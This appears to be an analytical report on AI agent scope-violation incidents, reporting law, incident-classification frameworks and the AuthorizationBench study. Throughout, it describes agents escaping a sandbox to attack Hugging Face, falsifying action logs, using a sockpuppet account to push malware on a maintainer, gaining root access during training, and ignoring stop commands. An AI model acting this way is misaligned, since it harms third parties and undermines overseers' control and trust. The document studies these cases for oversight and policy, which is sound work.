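The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It doesn't specify a number of days for them, but it does set deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) covers these deadlines.

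The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills the gap for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers who sign it agree to these deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
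| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the event. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because the attack may still be spreading.

None of these triggers depends on what the agent intended. The final report covers the agent's conduct later, in a required root-cause analysis that includes the model's outputs and any safeguards it bypassed. This order is sensible because the analysis takes longer than the deadline allows.

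### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
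- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

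Without injury or mass damage, only the deception clause can apply. Losing control of a model is not reportable in itself. A California State Assembly analysis shows that this was deliberate, because amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

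New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the deception clause and the thresholds for catastrophic risk. The main difference is the reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours, or 24 hours, as in California, if there is imminent danger. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its decision.

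### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face fits the EU code best. Agents ran code on the company's production servers and downloaded private code repositories, which seems enough to count as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

OpenAI may have had an earlier reporting deadline. On 5 July its responders found that agents had gained unauthorised access to Artifactory, inside the company's own network. If that was already a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But the code doesn't define "serious", and OpenAI could have argued that the damage so far was a few days' disruption to an internal service.

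The AI Act's own definition is less clear because it doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights, for example by exposing personal data.

The other doubt is whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report begins when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The code covers the "entire model lifecycle", but it can't extend the Act. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the break-in. If that release included Europe, the Act probably applied. It might not have applied to an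 attack by the research model alone, which would be strange, since the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that the attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, and adds that lawyers dispute how broadly the Act applies.

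In California, everything depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through it in July and found each part uncertain:

- **Deception of the developer.** Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified action logs that Wijk and colleagues reported a month later make this part of the clause much easier to meet, even if the falsifications were small.
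- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute is narrower than that. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym tested hacking skill.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part, because the attack injured nobody and cost little compared with the disasters the law describes. But the clause concerns the risk that an incident demonstrates, and the definition of catastrophic risk names both cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. About 700 agents did both. What nobody has shown is that this could plausibly have led to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

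The state has taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He said this before the public knew about the falsified logs, so his answer may be worth reconsidering. New York's law would raise the same doubts because it uses the same clause.

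A duty to report would have changed little about the timing. OpenAI went public on 21 July, earlier than any of these laws would have required if their deadlines were counted from 20 July. A reporting duty would have mattered more for the content, since the company chose what to include in its first account.

### The AISI tests

AISI would not have had to report anything under any of these rules, because they bind the companies that develop models. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the unauthorised actions, might have had to report them.

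In California and New York the answer is almost certainly no. Nobody was injured, and the deception clause covers only deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The agent that invented several identities instead deceived the maintainers of an open-source project. It is odd that a clause about deceptive models would not cover the year's clearest case of a model deceiving members of the public.

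The EU's rules probably set no deadline either. AISI found no resulting harm, and an attempt to plant malicious code is hard to call a serious breach if a maintainer rejects the code. But the EU code's phrase "including … cyberattacks" leaves some room to argue that a failed attack counts.

The AI Office can still learn of near misses another way under the code. Developers who have signed it must keep a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if events have seriously weakened that explanation, and the code gives near misses as an example. They must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, so if the code applied to that model, there is a good case that Anthropic needed to review its explanation.

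| Rule | Hugging Face attack | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably reportable, because a released model took part | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Reportable within 5 days | No deadline, but may require an updated Model Report |
| California SB 53 | Doubtful; the state says no | No |
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | Doubtful, for the same reasons | No |

### Near misses and the burden on regulators

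A rule that requires a report only after harm occurs produces no report while people can still prevent that harm. When OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and June, there had been no injury or serious damage, so a harm-based rule would not have required the company to tell anyone.

Arnold and Llerena add that the deception clause requires a company to know too much in advance. Nobody can decide whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk until somebody investigates it, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would make companies report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety and security. SAFE's voluntary draft already includes certain near misses.

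Without such a rule, reporting depends on how each company reads the law. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki even though nobody had shown measurable harm. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

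The usual reply is that wider rules would bury regulators in trivial reports, and the worry is reasonable. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests. If agents broke a limit in 0.8% of 10,000 runs (the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison), a single evaluation would produce 80 reports. Officials in California and New York must review every report a developer submits, and they could easily miss a serious one among 80 nearly identical notices.

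New York first tried a middle course. The earlier version of its law in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* covered critical failures of technical controls and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event also had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The invented identities in AISI's tests would have met the description of the behaviour without any need to show that the agent had deceived Anthropic, but the high threshold for risk would still have left room for dispute. Legislators repealed that text and adopted California's definitions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stronger California bill, now wants California to toughen SB 53.

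The objection about volume applies strongly to separate reports for every event, but much less to grouped reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine and anonymise minor events, with a brief immediate notice for serious ones. The EU code already lets developers put several similar incidents into one report. California and New York already require large developers to send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Legislators could require those summaries to include the number and type of scope violations that did no harm. A regulator reading OpenAI's summary for the second quarter of 2026 would then have learned about the message board before the agents used a new one to attack Hugging Face, provided the summary arrived by 10 July.

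## The case for classifying them as failures of the system around the agent

People who classify scope violations as system failures look for the conditions that made them possible, such as the task, the agent's access and missing safeguards, and for whoever could have changed those conditions. Without this information, a regulator who read in a quarterly summary that agents had broken their limits 80 times would not know why.

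Accident investigators in aviation and industry already work this way. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), used in aviation, sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Investigators classify a pilot's slip as an unsafe act, then look at cockpit conditions, flight planning and the airline's procedures.

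Another method, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should keep a system within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and points out that an AI can operate exactly as it was trained to and still create a hazard. Investigators who use CAST, the accident-analysis method built on STAMP, deliberately avoid assigning blame. As *AUDITA* (2026) notes, they ask why and how an accident happened, whereas insurers, courts and regulators also need to know who was responsible.

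It is less certain whether these methods suit AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats this as an open question because developers train AI systems on examples instead of specifying each procedure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers some encouragement. It applies three safety-engineering methods to developers' internal use of their models and identifies hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address. A language model helped generate the scenarios, so they are only candidates for investigation.

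### The argument over "going rogue"

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, many people said its models had "gone rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing the AI as acting on its own makes OpenAI look less responsible than it was. He told reporters that turning off safeguards was "a human decision", according to The Korea Times. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly complained that the companies were blaming the model when they could have admitted to a mistake in their experiment. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's disclosure described models so capable that they got out, rather than negligence or a misconfigured sandbox, so the apology also served as advertising. Fortune (2026) extends the criticism to words like "escape" and "hallucinate", which also make human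 responsibility harder to see.

These critics are right that people made important decisions. OpenAI's staff gave the agents tasks that no model had solved, let them share a package store and a credential, and kept the evaluation running on 27 June. If a responder records only that an agent went rogue, nobody will review those decisions.

Cools also said that the AI had followed specific instructions. Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, likewise argues that the model went rogue only to achieve its defined objective. This part of the criticism is weaker, because OpenAI's instructions called for complex attack paths but nobody had assigned Hugging Face as a target. Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, finds it "deeply misleading" to say that the models didn't go rogue, because the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI describes systems that pursue the objective they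 were given. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes much the same argument.

"System failure" can also be a convenient label for a model's developer. Anthropic first described its own three incidents as mainly a harness and operational failure, and Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside testing company. Both explanations drew attention away from the models the companies sell. When a developer calls an incident a "misconfiguration", responders should be as cautious about that word as they would be about "rogue".

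### Three groups of causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on HFACS and related methods to build a framework for agents. It has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is another word for the harness.
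- **Contextual factors** come with a particular job. They include the way the user defined the task, the agent's tools and the information available to it.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of system and contextual factors. They identify these errors from an agent's output and behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person. In the Codex deletions, for example, the mishandling of `$HOME` was an error in carrying out an action, and full access was a contextual factor. Whatever inclined the model to reuse that variable was probably a system factor.

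Investigators need three kinds of records to test such explanations. Activity logs contain the prompts, outside material, reasoning and actions. System documentation identifies the exact model version and what the developer had recently changed. Investigators may also need access to the model to rerun the event. Tool records show what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it and what errors occurred. The agent's reasoning and actions can provide evidence about all three groups of causes, but change logs help only with system factors, and tool records help only with contextual ones.

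These records may not last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when investigators need the logs, and keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work.

Public information is a poor basis for this analysis. When Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on the email attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot, they could tell that its scaffolding had failed to filter out the malicious instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken these for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Ezell and colleagues' framework also has no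 severity scale, so responders would have to use another scheme to rank incidents.

### The causes of the AISI incident

AISI published enough about its July tests to fill in most of the framework. Its 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The table combines AISI's findings with details that Willison reproduced from the technical report.

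| Group | What happened | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | The agent kept looking for a way through, even if it meant deceiving people | The model's developer |
| System: safeguards | The cyber classifiers were off | AISI and the developers |
| Contextual: task | Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it had to leave the intended scope; no prompt ruled out attacks on the open internet | AISI |
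| Contextual: tools | The agent had open internet access | AISI |
| Contextual: information | A search for keywords from the exercise turned up an unrelated software project | AISI, in part |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent apparently took that project for part of the exercise | The model's developer |
| Cognitive: decision-making | It tried to plant malicious code, then used a second account to vouch for the code | The model's developer |

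The last row would be hard to explain by settings alone. After someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then posted a supposedly independent review from its second account and planned to wait a few minutes so the two posts would not look coordinated.

AISI is responding to the contextual factors with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so someone could have questioned why this one didn't have them. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

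One cause doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In HFACS, this would fall under supervision or organisational influences. Ezell and colleagues describe these levels but don't give them a separate group. Investigators who use their framework should add one, or they may identify an incorrect setting without asking why nobody had changed it.

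### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, compared the two groups of tasks:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

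A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. This does not prove that agents went to the board only because their tasks were impossible. An unsolved task may be very hard but still possible, and agents that are stuck keep working after others have finished, so they have more time to find the board.

Time does seem to matter. OpenAI found that agents used the board more at higher reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model may reason. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven settings and about 7% at the highest. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. But Bouke also cites an experiment with 840 runs that found no unauthorised tool calls at low or maximum effort, where the tasks were solvable and the harness blocked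 the forbidden tools. More effort may be dangerous mainly when an agent can't solve its task and nothing blocks the forbidden action.

The clearest evidence that the system around the agent matters comes from OpenAI's preliminary tests, in which its production set-up cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the tests don't show which mattered more. But a drop that large is hard to explain if the cause lies entirely in the model.

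Faulty conditions can also shape a model during training. In one training task, an agent had to set the "updated" time of a social media post to a particular value, but the site's interface didn't allow this. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, which give complete control of a machine. It used them to gain root access for itself and change the time, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the Hugging Face attack.

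A responder who classified the attack by conduct would correctly record a disposition to get around obstacles, but OpenAI's own broken tasks had helped create that disposition. If a developer corrects the model but leaves such tasks in the training data, the next model will probably learn the same habit.

### When the limits drop out of the record

An agent can also lose track of its limits during a long job. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the full history with a summary. That summary may include the goal and the progress so far but omit what the agent must not do.

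Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this with five models in simulated workplaces, such as a mailbox or a cloud system. An agent could always complete its task within its limits. The researchers varied the time pressure, whether the summary kept the limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. They counted a violation only if the forbidden action had an effect. Bouke gives the rates over 1,200 runs:

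| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits dropped | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column are true by design, since an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist, so the second column is the important one. Pressure by itself made little difference. In ten further kinds of workplace, agents broke the missing limits in 62% of runs, and restoring the limits without changing anything else reduced the rate to 0%. Summaries that included the limits did no harm.

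When a harness deletes the instruction that sets an agent's limits from a summary, an engineer can fix this by copying the limits into every summary. A responder who looked only at the forbidden action might instead send the case to researchers as a fault in the model.

### The competing-hazards audit

Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task within scope, stop safely or produce an out-of-scope effect. If none of these happens, it tries again until its budget runs out. An effect is out of scope if it falls outside what the operator or the environment sanctions, whatever the agent intended. Bouke records blocked attempts separately, and they do not end the run. The failed probes of public data providers in May and June would therefore be out-of-scope attempts without an effect.

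The chance of an out-of-scope effect at a given attempt is:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and *b* is the chance that its environment lets it succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents tried forbidden actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment stopped about half. Training and instructions mainly reduce *a*, while isolation and narrower permissions mainly reduce *b*. The two aren't fully separate, because the environment also influences what an agent tries.

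If these chances stay constant, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is:

F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where *h* is the total chance that the run ends at a given attempt for any reason. Suppose that a task is impossible, the agent never gives up, and it has a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt. Within 100 attempts the probability reaches 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the agent also has a 3% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the probability can never exceed 25%, however long the run. A way to give up can therefore protect outsiders about as well as a stronger sandbox. In a coding benchmark that Bouke cites, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

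Bouke then audited 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026 and recorded whether the agent could have completed its task within scope:

| Could the agent complete the task within scope? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No | 6 |
| Yes | 3 |
| The reports do not say | 9 |
| A prohibited path was involved | 2 |
| It varied between cases | 1 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

Impossible tasks are common among the incidents where it is clear whether the task was possible, but in the largest group of incidents this is unknown. The coding is also unreliable, since two coders agreed on this question in only 55% of incidents. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other put "unknown". Bouke codes the task in the AISI incident as impossible, but "it varied" would be more accurate, because AISI says that some of the agents had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

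In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. Bouke takes this as a sign that permissive environments often contribute, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because organisations mostly report violations that took effect and rarely record attempts that a sandbox blocked.

The audit provides more information about whether agents stopped. The reports on 13 incidents state that the agent carried on without asking for help, but not whether it had a way to stop. In one other incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration had broken the command. It tried to give up seven more times. Classifying that run only by its out-of-scope effect would omit the most useful finding, that the harness gave the agent no working way to stop. Bouke recommends that every incident report state whether the agent could have finished its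 task within scope and whether it had a way to stop, both of which would be easy to record.

### What the user could see and stop

Wang and colleagues study a different part of the system, the interaction between the agent and the people around it. They selected their 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public collections and identified 12 kinds of failure. The agent had low autonomy in 453 incidents, meaning a person took part in each step, and high autonomy in the other 242, meaning it worked by itself between check-ins.

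Two of the 12 categories cover most scope violations:

| Category | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |

At high autonomy, boundary violations took two forms. In an unrequested action, the agent is asked only for information but takes an action with consequences, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. In task overreach, the agent acts on people or matters that the request didn't cover. For example, a coding agent built with the OpenClaw software had a contribution rejected because an AI had written it, then looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

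Ignored constraints fall under insufficient control, because the user set a limit but could not enforce it. Wang and colleagues put the Replit deletion in this category. They do not count these three forms separately, and one incident can belong to several categories.

Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. This gives no support to the idea that keeping a person involved is enough to prevent overreach. It doesn't prove that autonomy has no effect, since the collection covers only publicly reported cases.

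Failures differ more clearly in what the user can do about them. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated stop commands from its user. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. A responder can record those three things without explaining why the agent acted as it did. Independent coders also agreed well on the categories, much better than Bouke's coders did on whether a task was possible.

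### Violations on solvable tasks

The AISI incident also raises an objection to the system view. If agents overreached in runs where they had the instructions to solve the task properly, an impossible task can't be the full explanation.

Tests on ordinary work support the objection. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.1% in runs where they completed the task and, judging from the published totals, about a fifth in the rest, so agents that failed to finish were hardly more likely to overreach.

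But this objection defeats only the claim that impossible tasks cause scope violations, not the wider claim that the conditions an agent runs under do. Every run at AISI had open internet access, no cyber classifiers and no monitoring designed for the evaluation, whether or not the prompt was faulty. The tasks that Ying and colleagues used were always solvable, yet agents broke their limits in more than half of the runs in which the harness had dropped those limits and a forbidden action was available.

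Differences between models are a more serious problem for the system view. Five of the seven models AISI tested in broadly the same set-up took no unsanctioned action. Those five had only 44 runs between them, and some may have been less capable of such attacks. Still, Mythos 5 overreached far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests the model matters too. Bouke records three other intrusions, during tests by Irregular, in which Google's Gemini stopped once it recognised the target was real.

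Ezell and colleagues can account for these differences by counting training as a system factor. But if the "system" includes the model, every scope violation is a system failure, and the label doesn't distinguish between cases. It becomes useful when it names a specific condition, such as "unsolvable task", "limits missing from summary" or "no way to stop". An on-call engineer can check for some of these conditions within minutes, before anyone has explained the agent's behaviour, and then pause other runs with the same fault.

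## Whether an action is out of scope when nobody stated the limit

An engineer can restore a written limit that a harness drops from its summary, but in AISI's July tests nobody had written down the most important limit. AISI gave its agents open internet access and did not forbid social engineering (tricking people into helping with an attack), yet it counted 19 of the agents' actions as out of scope.

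According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents were to attack and named several systems as off limits. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI explains the omission by saying that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend.

When nobody stated the limit, an action can be classified under one of two rules. Under a written-limits rule, an action is out of scope only if it broke a limit that somebody had stated or that software enforced. Under a reasonable-principal rule, it is also out of scope if a reasonable principal would have refused to allow it.

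### Counting only written or enforced limits

A written-limits rule is quick to apply because the responder only has to compare the log with the instructions and settings, and two responders will usually get the same answer. The rule also makes it harder for an organisation to leave a system unrestricted and then blame the model. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* notes that AISI relied mainly on the prompt to contain its agents, and argues that "out of scope" must become a technical boundary enforced across every tool. That is good advice about containment, but it doesn't mean an agent may do whatever nobody has blocked. For example, Codex's full disk access did not authorise it to delete a home directory.

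In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport offers a related defence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, arguing that ExploitGym systems are designed to get round internet restrictions and hack into servers. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the test environment gave those agents no direct internet access. They broke an enforced limit, so even a written-limits rule counts the attack as a violation. Newport's argument would fit the AISI tests better, because the internet was open in those tests.

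At AISI, however, the rule would both miss a violation and flag acceptable behavior. Under it, the agent that invented identities to pressure a maintainer committed no violation, because nobody had banned this. Chaos Labs reports that in several runs a configuration error marked the intended entry point as out of scope. An agent that used that entry point would have committed a violation under the rule, even though it solved the task as AISI had planned.

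A defender of the rule could reply that AISI excluded everything else by naming the networks to attack. That gives the right answer about the maintainer, but it changes the rule so that an action is out of scope because nobody allowed it, rather than because somebody forbade it. This version can't be applied literally, because an agent takes hundreds of small steps that no prompt lists, and someone still has to decide which of them the request covered.

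### Asking what a reasonable principal would have refused

The worst of the AISI actions are clearly out of scope under the reasonable-principal rule, because no government institute would have agreed to trick a stranger into accepting malware. A commenter on *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* similarly argues that a hacking exercise would not have implicitly authorised the attack on Hugging Face.

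GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions at AISI are harder to judge. In one, it reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, tried to work around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software inside the simulated network. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

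OpenAI reports that AISI considered both actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. Reasonable people could disagree about signing up for a public service, since AISI wanted the agents to find their own tools and this comes close to that. The same argument does not cover putting attack code on the public internet.

The rule's main weakness is that responders have to apply it when they already know the outcome. A responder who has seen the empty folder will find it obvious that the owner would have refused, but the owner might have been pleased if the same clean-up had removed only junk.

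People often want an agent to take initiative. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 took more initiative than earlier models. This made it more actively helpful in ordinary coding, but it also tended to clean up code broadly when the user had asked for one specific change. Some developers will welcome the extra cleanup and others will have to undo it, so a responder can't assume that the principal would have refused an action just because nobody requested it.

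### How AuthorizationBench tests unstated limits

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on whether agents can stay within limits that nobody has stated. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its principal's instruction. The researchers took these cases from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They included a case only if a source outside the project supported the judgement that the agent had exceeded its authorisation.

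Each case became an "authorisation contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the authorisation. In one contract, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum through the user's account would exceed the authorisation. The agent sees the instruction but not the list of unauthorised actions.

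Language models built a working task from each contract and checked one another's work, and people reviewed the failures the models could not fix. The researchers produced 242 variants by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. An agent can complete every task within its limits, but the software does not block the forbidden action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses forbidden proposals, but never volunteers the limit.

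Each task puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. The researchers call these pressures situational triggers and list 14:

| Source | Trigger | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or settings | Vague scope | The request gives a goal but not how far to go |
| | Ambiguous wording | Two readings are plausible, but the user meant one |
| | Lingering instruction | An expired order still seems to apply |
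| | Unranked criteria | No option meets every requirement |
| | Conflicting authorisations | A standing setting contradicts the current request |
| Environment | Information from other sessions | The agent relies on it instead of checking the current session |
| | Too much input | An early detail that defines the limit gets lost |
| | Adjacent item | Something urgent or similar sits beside the task |
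| | Inconvenient proper route | A forbidden shortcut takes fewer steps |
| | Changed technology | The documentation no longer matches the system |
| | Shifted social norms | Social cues bring an unwritten norm into play |
| | Persuasion | Someone without authority makes the action sound reasonable |
| | Direct injection | Planted text orders the forbidden action |
| | Forged authorisation | A fake policy or approval seems to widen the scope |

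Only the last two involve an attacker. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged each run against the contract. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing its judgments, and the two agreed on authorisation in 97 of them.

### What raised and lowered the violation rate

The overall violation rate was 19.2%, but it differed between models:

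| Model | Low effort | High effort | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.7% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol but hurt Claude Sonnet 5, so it is not a general remedy. The harness affected the results for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, broke limits in about 14% of runs with two harnesses and 18.9% with the third, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 helped build the tasks, which could have given them an advantage, but they finished at opposite ends of the table.

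In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, ordinary pressure caused more violations than malicious injections did: agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6%. Developers may have trained models more to resist injections than to notice where a request naturally stops. The paper does not give a separate rate for each trigger, so it does not show, for example, whether vague instructions are worse than inconvenient rules.

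Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. It may not be causal, because agents that ask questions may be more careful anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and broke a limit, it asked only after its first forbidden action.

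The researchers also separated authorisation from harm. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent instead archives several unimportant threads and deletes some promotions itself. The user loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision that was the user's to make.

In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it did not. The difference was not significant. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations. That share depends on how many such tasks the researchers included, so it is not an estimate of the share in everyday use, but it shows how much a count based only on harm could leave out.

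These results weaken the argument that it is unfair to hold an agent to a limit nobody stated. Agents stayed within such limits in about four out of five runs, although sometimes they may not have thought of the out-of-scope action. A rule that counted only written limits would excuse most of the violations, because the agents usually had no explicit prohibition.

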